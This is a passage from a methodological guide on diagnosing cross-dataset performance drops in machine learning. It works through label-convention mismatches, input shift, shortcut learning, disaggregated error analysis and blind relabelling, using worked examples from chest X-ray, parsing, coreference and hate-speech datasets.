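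Cohen and colleagues also trained one network with a separate output for each combination of dataset and finding. They then added a penalty that pushed together the weights for the same finding in different datasets. The weights for some findings, such as mass, nodule and fibrosis, still didn't merge. The datasets may define those findings differently. Because each output learned only from its own dataset, the network may also need different weights to handle each hospital's images.

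#### Evidence for a difference in the images

Rafferty and Rajan's later matrix is harder to explain by labels alone. They used six labels, including cardiomegaly and effusion, and only images taken from back to front, because differences in X-ray direction are known to cause poor transfer. The table gives AUC averaged over their seven networks.

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | PadChest |
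|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| NIH | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Models trained on other datasets all do badly on CheXpert, including those trained on MIMIC-CXR, even though the same program labelled both datasets. The best transfer is between NIH and PadChest, which come from different countries and were labelled by different programs from reports in different languages. A shared labelling program doesn't guarantee a shared convention, because radiologists at two hospitals may write their reports differently. Still, if label differences were the main cause of poor transfer, one would expect better transfer between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert than between NIH and PadChest.

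Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to guess which of the four collections an image came from, and it reached an F1 of 0.99. The images contain text markers and traces of processing that could serve as shortcuts, though this doesn't prove that the diagnostic models used them. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses heatmaps to look for the parts of an X-ray that such guesses depend on.

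This matrix warrants caution because Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, and AUC from CheXpert to PadChest varied between 0.54 and 0.88 depending on the network. Scores near chance are also surprising because the labels include two of the findings that transferred best for Cohen and colleagues. It would be worth ruling out a fault in how the images or labels were prepared before attributing the low scores to shortcuts or label differences.

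#### Errors in the labels

A third possibility is that the labelling programs misread the reports. Cohen and colleagues thought better programs might not help much, because two programs had disagreed on at most 2.6% of MIMIC-CXR reports for any finding, but two programs can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. For 70 of the CheXpert images, at least one radiologist disagreed with the label, and in 64 of those the original report supported the radiologist. In one MIMIC-CXR example, the report had nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the program recorded pneumonia. Such labels are errors, since no hospital's convention would count a report like that as positive. The sample contained 20 images per label, so the error rate across the whole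 collection could be quite different.

#### Changing only the labels

Keeping the images fixed is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of labels. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) used 650 X-rays from Cambridge. Two radiologists labeled each image without its report and each report without its image, and a senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images.

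For consolidation, kappa between the two sets of report labels was 0.94, but kappa between report labels and the final image labels was about 0.22. Of the 148 positives in one annotator's report labels, 93 were not positive in the image labels. Effusion, which is easy to see, had the highest agreement between report and image labels, with a kappa of about 0.55. Part of the disagreement between report and image labels is noise, because the radiologists often disagreed with each other about the images (their kappa for atelectasis was 0.15).

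Fytas and colleagues then scored the same models against each set of labels. For consolidation, the average AUC was 0.77 against image labels and 0.71 against report labels. The model that ranked first against the image labels ranked thirteenth against the report labels, so changing only the labels can change which model looks best. The 0.06 difference in average AUC is small compared with the losses of around 0.3 that are common in Rafferty and Rajan's matrix. The comparison is rough because the models and findings differ, but it suggests that labels account for only part of losses that large.

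Nearly all of these models were trained on report labels, yet their predictions matched the image labels better. A likely reason is that radiologists who write reports know the patient's history. They may call a dense area consolidation because the patient has symptoms of an infection, and no model can learn about those symptoms from the image.

### Models that learn the quirks of a dataset

Shortcuts are easier to study in text, because researchers can delete the words that ought to matter. Feger and colleagues removed function words and punctuation, which made up about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The remaining words mostly identify the topic and give little sign of whether anyone is arguing. The researchers tested three standard language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT,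 along with WRAP, which had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on new topics.

| Model | Average macro-F1 over the matrix | With function words removed |
|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Feger and colleagues conclude that the three standard models hardly use the structure of an argument when applied to a new dataset. But the average scores across datasets were already close to chance, so they had little room to fall. Scores from training and testing on the same dataset are better evidence. On one set of medical abstracts, the best reference score was 0.89, and models trained and tested without function words still reached 0.83 to 0.87. A model can evidently get most of those labels right from vocabulary alone.

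If the source guideline defines an argument by its structure, a model that relies on topic words will mislabel text on new topics under that guideline. Those errors are model failures, and they would also appear on a target dataset with an identical guideline. But argument datasets also define claims differently, as described in the first step, and Feger and colleagues say this limits transfer as well. Their matrix can't separate the two causes. Training on 16 datasets together raised the average to between 0.63 and 0.66, and removing function words then lowered it by 3 or 4 points for every model except DistilBERT. More varied data may reduce the reliance on topic words, although these models were also trained on much more data.

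Annotation quirks can also raise a cross-dataset score. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences in the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets to fit a given label, and their habits left clues to the answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained models on the second sentence alone, which makes the real task impossible. The model trained on SNLI had an AUC of 0.85 on that dataset and about 0.63 on both MultiNLI and SICK, a dataset built by another method. On a fourth dataset, JOCI, it was close to chance, and the model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 there, slightly worse than guessing.

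Zhang and colleagues then reweighted the training examples to make the second sentence alone less informative about the label, and retrained a model that reads both sentences. With one setting, the model trained on MultiNLI improved from 41% to 49% accuracy on JOCI but dropped from 68% to 64% on SNLI. JOCI's labels hadn't changed, so the gain there can't come from a better match between conventions. Rerunning a train-and-test matrix after a correction like this is useful because a recovery in scores suggests that shortcuts had lowered them. The cause remains unclear if scores stay low, since the correction may have missed some shortcuts.

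### Splitting a drop into changed inputs and changed labels

The domain-adaptation bounds limit how large the target error can be. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead divide the observed increase in error into parts. The difficulty is that we can compare p(y|x) only for inputs that occur in both datasets. They therefore define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the source and the target, its shared weight is proportional to

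p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let r_source(x) be the model's error rate on input x by the source labels, and r_target(x) its error rate by the target labels. Writing E for an average over the named distribution, the increase in error is the sum of three terms:

1. E_shared[r_source] − E_source[r_source], the effect of moving from source inputs to shared ones.
2. E_shared[r_target − r_source], the effect of the change in p(y|x) on shared inputs.
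3. E_target[r_target] − E_shared[r_target], the effect of moving from shared inputs to target ones.

Suppose the source annotators label any post with a slur as hateful, while the target annotators exempt quoted slurs. The target dataset also contains newer slang that the source dataset lacks.

| Kind of post | Share of source | Share of target | Shared weight | Error by source labels | Error by target labels |
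|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slur | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Slur | 40% | 40% | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| New slang | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 40% |

The model's error is 8% on the source and 27% on the target, an increase of 19 points. On the shared distribution, it is 7.5% by the source labels and 20% by the target labels, so the three terms are −0.5, 12.5 and 7 points. Most of the increase comes from the change in labels, and most of the rest from the slang. However, the middle term depends on the shared weights, so it does not exactly measure how much the label mismatch adds to the error on the target. Posts with slurs make up 40% of the target, so the extra 25 points of error on them add 10 points to the overall error there.

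With real data, p(x) and q(x) are unknown, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source items from target items. If there are equal numbers of each, they weight every source item by the estimated probability that it came from the target, and every target item by the estimated probability that it came from the source. Items that the classifier confidently assigns to their own dataset get almost no weight.

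They tested the method by using census data to predict whether people have a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost accuracy on the general population, and the method correctly attributed most of the loss to the third term. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

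#### When p(y|x) changes but the rules do not

Another of their tests shows why a large middle term doesn't prove a convention mismatch. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, without education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to a change in p(y|x). But having a job means the same thing in both states. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects their chance of employment. With education added as an input, the model's accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

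Suppose that among people of the same age and sex, 80% of graduates and 50% of others have a job. If 20% of this group are graduates in one place and 60% in another, 56% of the group have a job in the first place and 68% in the second. When x includes only age and sex, p(y|x) therefore differs between the two places. The same can happen with X-rays if radiologists at two hospitals apply the same rule but use a medical history that the image doesn't show. An evaluator who finds a large middle term should list the information that was available to the annotators but missing from x, and add it to x where possible.

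The middle term is also hard to estimate for images. Rafferty and Rajan's network could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, so very few images would count as shared. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem with satellite photographs by replacing each image with features computed by a trained network, but the result then depends on the network. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to make features from the two datasets look alike. The second lost less accuracy to changed inputs and much more to changed p(y|x), although the photographs and labels were the same for both. When features replace images, the middle term can be large because the network has discarded information needed to predict the label, even if every annotator followed the same rule.

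## Fourth step: see whether errors fall where the rules differ

A single score in a cross-corpus matrix doesn't show whether a drop of 15 points comes from a few kinds of item or from all of them. The guideline comparison from the first step suggests which items to check. If annotators flag quoted slurs under the source guideline but not under the target guideline, a model that learned the source rule should lose most of its points by flagging too many posts that quote slurs.

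Disaggregated evaluation means scoring each type of item separately. The term is common in work on fairness, where the types are usually groups of people, as in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021). Here the types come from the differences between two guidelines.

### How to run the test

For each difference, write a rule that lets a program pick out the items it affects, such as a word list that finds posts containing a slur. Score each type separately, along with everything that falls outside the types, and then ask:

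1. Are the errors concentrated in the types where the guidelines differ?
2. Do they run in the predicted direction (false alarms or misses)?
3. Does the reference model, trained under the target's rules, succeed on the same items?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 target posts contain a slur, and in 40 of those the writer quotes it to condemn it. The target annotators labelled these 40 harmless, while the source annotators would have labelled all 100 hateful.

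| Model and error | 100 posts with a slur | 900 posts without |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained model, false alarms | 36 | 40 |
| Source-trained model, misses | 3 | 32 |
| Reference model, false alarms | 8 | 36 |
| Reference model, misses | 6 | 27 |

The source-trained model makes 111 errors and the reference model makes 77. Of the 34 extra errors, 25 are on posts with a slur, which make up only a tenth of the dataset. Nearly all of the source-trained model's errors on these posts are false alarms, as predicted, and the reference model labels 86 of the 100 correctly. A difference in rules is a good explanation for those 25 errors, but the other nine must have a different one.

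If the reference model had also failed on posts with slurs, the more likely causes would be hard items or noisy labels, as in the third step. If the extra errors had been misses, the rule about quoted slurs could not have caused them.

Selecting a type of post by its content is better than selecting it by its label. If a type contained only quoted slurs, none of its posts would be hateful under the target labels, so every error on it would be a false alarm, whatever the cause.

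Even when the answer to all three questions is yes, the difference in rules may not have caused the errors. The source data may have contained so few slurs that the model never learned to handle them, while the reference model saw many in training. One way to check is to find another type that is equally rare in the source data but that both guidelines label alike. If the source-trained model does just as badly on that type, unfamiliar input is enough to explain the errors.

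### A parser moves from news to biomedical text

Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues (2007) did an early analysis of this kind in *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing*. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to its head, the word it depends on. In "red car", "car" is the head of "red". The researchers were competing to adapt a parser to a new field without labelled training data from it. They had about 15,000 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and a large amount of unlabelled biomedical text. Their parser found the correct head for 90% of words in held-back news text and 84% in biomedical text.

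They then broke down the loss by part of speech. The error rate rose by 23 points for digits and 9 points for nouns, compared with 2 to 5 points for verbs, conjunctions, prepositions, adjectives and determiners. Nouns make up 33% of the biomedical words and digits less than 4%, so multiplying each increase by its share of the words suggests that nouns account for about 3 of the 6 points lost and digits for less than 1.

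The digits come from strings such as "K=10% (3/29)", which the biomedical guideline covers but which don't occur in the news text. These strings were therefore new to the parser, and the source rules didn't cover them.

The guidelines do conflict on nouns. The news annotators gave noun phrases a flat structure to save work. In "the New York State Insurance Department", every other word depends directly on "Department". The biomedical annotators marked the internal structure. The table shows both rules applied to four words from one of their phrases, "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1".

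| Word | Head under the biomedical guideline | Head under the flat news rule |
|---|---|---|
| enzyme | none within the phrase (it heads the phrase) | P1-1 |
| glutathione | transferase | P1-1 |
| transferase | P1-1 | P1-1 |
| P1-1 | enzyme | none within the phrase (it heads the phrase) |

The parser attached every word to "P1-1", as the flat rule requires. Dredze and colleagues take this as a sign that the parser was applying the news guideline to text annotated under a different one.

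The example is ambiguous because "glutathione transferase P1-1" is an appositive, a phrase that says which enzyme is meant, and the news guideline also has a rule for appositives. In "Howard Mosher, president and chief executive officer", the name is the head and the description depends on it. A news annotator who recognised the biomedical phrase as an appositive might therefore have made "enzyme" the head, as the biomedical annotators did. Dredze and colleagues say the parser missed the construction because there were no commas. If so, the parser was wrong to make "P1-1" the head of the whole phrase, and only the link from "glutathione" clearly reflects a difference in rules.

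The guidelines also affected the parser's input. The parser relied on part-of-speech tags, and about 10% of the tags in the news text mark proper nouns, such as the names of people and companies. The annotators tagged gene and protein names as common nouns, so the proper-noun tag almost disappeared from the biomedical text and the parser lost a cue it had learned to use.

### What supplying the right answers proves

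To confirm that nouns were the problem, Dredze and colleagues gave the correct links between nouns to a simpler parser, which scores each link on its own. Its accuracy on the biomedical text rose from 78% to 87%. They conclude that most of the loss came from these links.

This shows where many of the errors were, but not what caused them. Supplying the right answer fixes an error whether the parser followed another rule, didn't know the word or misread the phrase. Some of the 9 points may also come from other words, since adjectives, determiners and prepositions often attach to nouns. A useful control would have been to supply the noun links on news text as well. If accuracy had risen by 9 points there too, links between nouns would be hard whatever the guideline. The paper reports no such control, and it doesn't give the simpler parser's accuracy on news text, so we can't calculate how much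 of the loss the noun links explain.

Unfamiliar vocabulary is the main rival explanation. The loss was 4 points for links whose words had both appeared in the training data, 15 when one word was unknown, and 26 when both were. Dredze and colleagues found that most of the unknown words were nouns, and concluded that the noun problem caused the unknown-word errors. But the same overlap would exist if unknown words had caused the noun errors. To test this, one could score links between familiar nouns and links between unfamiliar nouns separately. If the parser still wrongly attached familiar nouns to the last word of the phrase, unfamiliar vocabulary could not be the reason.

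The outcome of the competition fits the guideline explanation. Dredze and colleagues tried new features, combinations of parsers and extra weight on news sentences that resembled the biomedical ones. None of this helped their best parser, yet they came third out of 12 teams without any adaptation. Unlabelled text can't show how another team of annotators analysed noun phrases, so methods that rely on it should fail if the guidelines are the main problem, but they could also fail because they are weak. The team had only 200 labelled biomedical sentences, so they had no reference parser to show how well a model could learn the biomedical labels.

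### Seven coreference datasets

Porada and colleagues had the reference models that this analysis lacked. They tested coreference models on seven English datasets and trained one architecture, LingMess, on each of the three largest. OntoNotes contains news, conversations, web pages and biblical text. PreCo contains reading passages from English exams. Phrase Detectives contains encyclopedia articles, fiction and technical text, and its training labels come from people playing an online game.

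Porada and colleagues take their distinction between a construct (the concept) and its operationalisation (the procedure for measuring it) from measurement theory, the part of social science concerned with measuring things that can't be observed directly. Whether two general statements about "dogs" refer to the same thing is a question about the construct of coreference. The OntoNotes rule that annotators should mark only the main verb of a verb phrase, even when another expression refers to the whole phrase, is a matter of operationalisation. Scores can differ even when datasets share a construct and differ only in operationalisation. It is often hard to tell which of the two has changed. Porada and colleagues found that dataset documentation rarely separates them, and that the rules for some expressions could count as either.

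From the guidelines they derived four types of mention (an expression that refers to something) that a program can find from the grammar of a sentence:

| Type | Example | OntoNotes guideline | PreCo guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | "a farm", or a plural without an article | Link mainly to pronouns and definite phrases | Link freely |
| Compound modifier | "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" | Link only certain proper nouns | Link freely |
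| Copular | "he" and "the teacher" in "he is the teacher" | Do not link | Link |
| Nested | "himself" inside "he himself" | Mark only the larger phrase if both have the same head | Mark both |

For each mention, the B³ score compares the group annotators put it in with the group the model put it in. Recall is the share of the annotators' group that the model's group includes, and precision is the share of the model's group that the annotators' group includes. If annotators linked four mentions and the model linked only two of them, each of those two has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. The score for a type is the average over mentions of that type only.

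This is how two of the LingMess models did on PreCo, in F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Type | Annotated mentions | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 25,983 | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| Generic | 3,520 | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Compound modifier | 2,163 | 5.0 | 77.1 |
| Copular | 1,410 | 0.8 | 63.7 |
| Nested | 1,760 | 11.6 | 55.9 |

The OntoNotes-trained model is 12 points behind overall but 44 to 72 points behind on the types where the guidelines differ. The PreCo-trained model does well on the same mentions, so the labels are consistent enough to learn.

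#### Two ways to measure the gap

Porada and colleagues define two gaps. If f(X) is a model's score on the source test set X, f(Y) its score on a target test set Y, and X_t and Y_t the mentions of type t in each, then

aggregate gap = |f(X) − f(Y)|

type gap = |f(X_t) − f(Y_t)|

A type gap much larger than the aggregate gap means the loss is concentrated in that type. The OntoNotes-trained model scores 79.5 on OntoNotes and 64.2 on PreCo, an aggregate gap of 15.3. For generic mentions, it scores 54.1 and 12.0, a type gap of 42.1.

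These formulas compare one model on two test sets, and the generic mentions in one set may be harder than those in the other. The gaps listed in the paper's appendix instead compare two models on the same test set, which gives 12.1 for all mentions on PreCo and 58.5 for generic ones. This comparison is better for diagnosis because the test items are the same for both models. Both calculations take the absolute value, which discards the direction of the errors, so precision and recall are needed to determine it.

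#### Do the errors run in the predicted direction?

PreCo's guideline allows more links for all four types, so a model trained on PreCo should make too many links on OntoNotes. Its precision should drop much more than its recall.

| Type (annotated mentions in OntoNotes) | Recall, OntoNotes-trained | Recall, PreCo-trained | Precision, OntoNotes-trained | Precision, PreCo-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
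| All mentions (19,764) | 77.6 | 62.5 | 81.6 | 45.8 |
| Generic (1,182) | 47.0 | 52.9 | 63.8 | 8.1 |
| Compound modifier (412) | 81.2 | 73.5 | 80.9 | 14.3 |
| Copular (12) | 66.7 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 0.4 |
| Nested (247) | 48.5 | 20.7 | 65.2 | 2.0 |

The PreCo-trained model has slightly higher recall on generic mentions than the model trained on OntoNotes, but its precision is very low because it adds many links that the OntoNotes guideline excludes. It predicted 1,158 copular mentions where the annotators had marked 12.

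Results on Phrase Detectives make it hard to argue that one model is simply weaker. The Phrase Detectives guideline, like PreCo's, allows links between generic mentions. The OntoNotes-trained model scores higher than the PreCo-trained model overall, 69.8 against 56.9, but on generic mentions it scores 8.3 against 42.9. If the PreCo-trained model were worse on every type of mention, it would not lead by about 35 points on a type where its training rule matches the test set's.

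#### How much do the four types explain?

Recall gives part of the answer, because overall recall is an average over all annotated mentions. On OntoNotes, the PreCo-trained model's recall is 15 points lower than the OntoNotes-trained model's. If the four types don't overlap, weighting each type's difference by its number of mentions shows that together they contribute about 0.2 of those 15 points. The contribution is small because they make up only 9% of the mentions and the gain on generic mentions cancels most of the losses.

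Verb phrases can't account for much of the rest. PreCo excludes them and the PreCo-trained model never links them, but even the OntoNotes-trained model finds only about 15% of them. Most of the missing recall must therefore involve ordinary mentions, where the two guidelines appear to agree. The cause could be the change from exam passages to news and conversation, or an unlisted difference in the guidelines. The evidence for a convention mismatch is strong for the extra links on these four types and weak for the links the model missed.

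#### A reference model that fails

The LingMess model trained on Phrase Detectives shows why a reference model needs to be checked before it is relied on. It scored 36.8 on its own test set, far below the 69.8 of the OntoNotes-trained model. It scored 0.0 on the 127 compound modifiers in that test set, although the Phrase Detectives guideline doesn't restrict them. The players who labelled the training portion and the experts who labelled the test portion may have followed different habits, or the model may have learned badly. In either case, its failure to link compound modifiers in other datasets is little evidence of how the guidelines differ.

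#### Failures under the same guideline

Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes (2021), in *OntoGUM*, tried to remove the difference in guidelines by using fixed rules to convert the annotations of GUM, a corpus that covers 12 genres, to the OntoNotes scheme. Coreference systems still did nearly 15–20% worse on the converted corpus than on OntoNotes, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poor generalisation or hidden overfitting. If the conversion is accurate, a loss of that size can occur even when the guidelines are the same.

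Porada and colleagues doubt that the conversion that produced OntoGUM is fully accurate. The LingMess model trained on OntoNotes has an F1 of 55.6 on nested mentions in OntoNotes and 0.0 in OntoGUM. They read the nested links that models made in OntoGUM and found many of a kind the conversion had removed, such as a link between "itself" and "the bed itself". They suspect that the two teams understood the same guideline differently, which would be a difference in operationalisation.

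The F1 of 0.0 is very unreliable because the OntoGUM test set has only two annotated nested mentions. On types with larger counts, the same model drops from 54.1 to 20.4 for generic mentions (169 in OntoGUM) and from 81.0 to 47.5 for compound modifiers (64). Both drops are much larger than the overall drop of 14 points, and could come from the conversion, the new genres or both.

#### Correlation and cause

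Porada and colleagues say that their study establishes only correlations. OntoNotes and PreCo also differ in genre, annotators and size (PreCo has about 13 times as many training documents), and any of these could affect some types more than others. They also made many comparisons at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, so a few of the smaller gaps they flag are probably due to chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of 60 points on more than a thousand mentions.

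A further experiment would be easy because a program can already find copular mentions. One could delete the copular links from PreCo's training data, retrain the model on the same texts and test it on OntoNotes again. If PreCo's rule is the cause, most of the 1,158 copular predictions should disappear.

### The same test with language models

The direction of errors is especially useful when evaluating language models, because they often learn from several conventions at once. Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 3 on 27 coreference datasets together, including two French ones with very different rules. Annotators of Democrat marked every referring expression, about 28 per 100 words, while those of LitBankFr marked only certain categories, such as people and places, about 14 per 100 words. The model marked 28%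 too few mentions on Democrat and 64% too many on LitBankFr. Both results come to between 20 and 22 mentions per 100 words, a compromise between the two rules.

The texts are unlikely to be the reason. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of LitBankFr consists of excerpts from Democrat. A model that was just poor at finding mentions in French novels would probably err in the same direction on both datasets.

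The effect on the average score was modest, though. When Bourgois and colleagues trained the model further on each dataset separately, its average F1 reached 61.4, compared with 60.2 after a similar amount of training on all the datasets together. Longer joint training may have helped the model tell the datasets apart, or conflicting rules may matter much less for most of the 27 datasets than for the French pair.

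Faulty data preparation can also concentrate errors in one type and one direction. The Latin dataset in the same collection had very low scores, which Bourgois and colleagues attributed to Latin being an ancient language with little training data. Novák and colleagues later discovered that the program converting the dataset had dropped one of its two kinds of coreference annotation. A model that found the missing links would have lost points for doing so. After the conversion was repaired, a baseline system's F1 rose from 6.8 to 37 in a preliminary test.

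Sometimes a labeling rule depends on where a sentence appears, which makes the affected sentences easy to find. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (2026) describes a dataset of hospital discharge notes in which every sentence under certain headings was automatically labeled "patient instructions". A sentence telling the patient to stop taking the drug Lasix often got only that label. Language models added a medication label as well, which counted as a false positive. If the labeling rule explains these errors, they should be common under those headings and rare elsewhere, which would be simple to count.

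If the guidelines suggest no obvious types, the errors can suggest some. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, sort errors by dataset label and model label, counting A labelled as B separately from B labelled as A. In ten medical abstracts, GPT-5's largest group of errors was seven general disease terms it had left unmarked. They then infer the rule by comparing such errors with similar cases that the model got right. Errors will always seem concentrated in a type found this way, because it was chosen for having many of them, so it needs testing on new items. Kim and colleagues used 100 other abstracts for their final scores.

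Automatic types have a limit, as an example from opinion analysis shows. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) asked language models to list what a review praises or criticises, under a rule that each target must be a phrase in the text. For "It arrived so fast and customer service was great", the dataset lists only "customer service". One model added "delivery" and another added "arrival", both with a positive opinion. These are sensible readings, but neither word is in the sentence, so the scoring treated them as hallucinations. The models had some evidence of the rule, because their prompts contained 5 to 15 annotated examples. Negi and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but a program could count the targets that don't appear in the text.

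That count would also include a third model's answer that the reviewer was unhappy about the "price". This answer is wrong under any convention, but it differs from the reference label in the same type and direction as "delivery". Only a person who reads the individual errors, ideally without knowing which label came from the model, can tell the two cases apart.

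## Fifth step: relabel a sample without knowing whose label is whose

Counting errors by type shows where a model loses points, but to learn why it lost a particular point, someone has to read the item and apply the rules. Reviewers who know which label came from the model may judge it too kindly or too harshly, depending on what they hope to find, so they shouldn't be told. Researchers call this blind adjudication, and it also provides an estimate of *a*, the share of agreed items, which determines the ceiling.

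### How to run it

- Draw the items at random from the whole target dataset, not only from the model's errors.
- Train the annotators on the source guideline and have them label some held-back source items first. If their labels don't match the existing ones, they are applying a third convention, as the newcomers in Korre and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.
- Ask at least two people, preferably three, to label each target item under the source guideline. They should see neither the model's output nor the dataset's label.
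- Have other people label the same items under the target guideline.
- Let everyone answer "ambiguous" when the rule supports both labels, and "unsure" when they can't tell how it applies.
- Compare the new labels with the model's output and the dataset's labels only at the end, and report how often the adjudicators agreed with each other.

The agreement figure matters because careless adjudication can look like a convention mismatch. Of the 1,000 posts in the earlier sections, 860 are agreed and 140 disputed. A single adjudicator who mislabels 5% of posts at random would turn 43 agreed posts into apparent disputes and hide 7 real ones, giving 176 disputed posts instead of 140. The majority vote of three such adjudicators would give about 145, if their errors are independent.

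Labelling from scratch works well when there are only two labels, but adjudicators may have to compare finished annotations when a task has many acceptable answers. *TalkTag* (Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues, 2026) did this for a program that marks grammatical errors in transcripts of children's speech. The reviewer saw the child's utterance with the candidate annotations and rated each candidate correct, incorrect, ambiguous or unsure. A separate file recorded which candidate came from the model, and nobody opened it until the review was over.

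Both candidates in that review used the same notation, so the format revealed little about their sources. A chatbot's answer, unlike the dataset's label, often comes with a fluent explanation, which reveals the answer's source and gives readers reasons to accept it. The evaluator should therefore remove explanations and shuffle the order of the candidates before anyone reads them.

### Sorting the errors

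Suppose the model flags a post that the target dataset labels harmless. The adjudicators' labels under the two guidelines determine what kind of error this is:

| Source guideline | Target guideline | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Genuine model failure |
| Hateful | Harmless | Convention mismatch |
| Hateful | Hateful | Label error in the target dataset |
| Harmless | Hateful | Model failure and label error together |
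| Ambiguous or unsure under either guideline | | Ambiguity |

Labels made under the source guideline alone can't distinguish a convention mismatch from a label error, because the model's output is correct under that guideline in both cases. If the budget doesn't cover labeling everything twice, the second round should start with the errors where the model's output matched the source label.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) quotes a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, that asks for a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things. The answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, although another option is a sudden drop in the animal food supply. This is a label error, because no ecological convention treats ozone as living. A question from a different test is ambiguous. It asks what a self-referential book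 by "Kramer" might be about, and the key gives "coffee table" because of an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, but "bedside table" is just as good an answer to anyone who hasn't seen it.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a real difference in convention. One question asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system. Physicists can write the interaction with Pauli matrices or with spin operators, which are half as large, and the energies differ by a factor of four. The question doesn't specify which, so a solver and an answer key can each be right by their own convention.

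Free-form answers need another category, because the scoring program can be wrong. In the same audit, a scoring program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

### The 1,000 posts, relabelled

Suppose that a model has an accuracy of 0.80 on the 1,000 posts, that the target labels contain no slips, and that adjudicators relabel every post under the source guideline:

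| | 860 agreed posts | 140 disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the source label | 783 | 123 |
| Model departs from the source label | 77 | 17 |

Of the model's 200 errors, 77 are on agreed posts and 123 are on disputed posts where it followed the source rule. The difference in convention therefore accounts for about 62% of the errors. The model is right on 906 posts by the source convention, an accuracy of 0.91.

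The convention accounts for 12.3 of the lost points and the model for 7.7. Comparing the score with the ceiling of 0.86 would suggest 14 and 6 instead, because on 17 disputed posts the model broke the source rule and happened to give the target label, which added 1.7 points to its score.

Relabelling 1,000 posts is expensive, so suppose we relabel a random 200. We would expect about 40 errors, about 25 of them caused by the convention. The 95% confidence interval for the convention's share of the errors runs from 47% to 76%, so we couldn't be confident that it caused most of them. We would also expect about 28 disputed posts, which puts the ceiling between 0.81 and 0.90.

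If the main question is what caused the errors, we can learn more from the same amount of relabeling by drawing 100 posts from the model's 200 errors and 100 from the 800 posts where it matches the dataset. With 62 mismatches among the 100 errors, the interval narrows to between 52% and 71%. To estimate anything about the whole dataset, such as the ceiling, we then have to count each sampled error twice and each sampled match eight times. We should shuffle the two halves together before giving them to the adjudicators, so that they can't tell from the batch a post is in whether the model and the dataset disagree about it.

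Ambiguous cases are best reported as a range. If 40 errors consist of 22 mismatches, 12 failures and 6 ambiguous posts, the convention accounts for between 55% and 70% of them, before allowing for sampling error.

### Why reviewing only the errors flatters the model

The sample should include items on which the model and the dataset agree, because reviewing only the errors can only raise the measured accuracy. In the example, a reviewer who applied the source rules to the 200 errors would mark 123 of the model's answers correct and report a corrected accuracy of 0.923. The correct figure is 0.906, because the model also departed from the source rule on 17 posts where it matched the target label, and a review of errors would miss those.

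In the notation of the earlier identity, reviewing only the errors gives an accuracy of 1 − e1, while the accuracy by the source convention is 1 − e1 − e2. The review therefore overstates accuracy by e2, which is 0.017 here. The overstatement is small for a good model, but it can be much larger. The model in the section on the ceiling that scored 0.84 had e1 = 0.14 and e2 = 0.12, so reviewing only its errors would give 0.86, although it follows the source convention on only 74% of posts.

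Label errors cause the same bias. If a label is wrong and the model makes the same mistake, the item counts as correct and nobody checks it. Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a laboratory test by "discrepant testing", which means rechecking only the samples on which the new test and the reference disagree. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives discrepant testing as an example of how bias arises.

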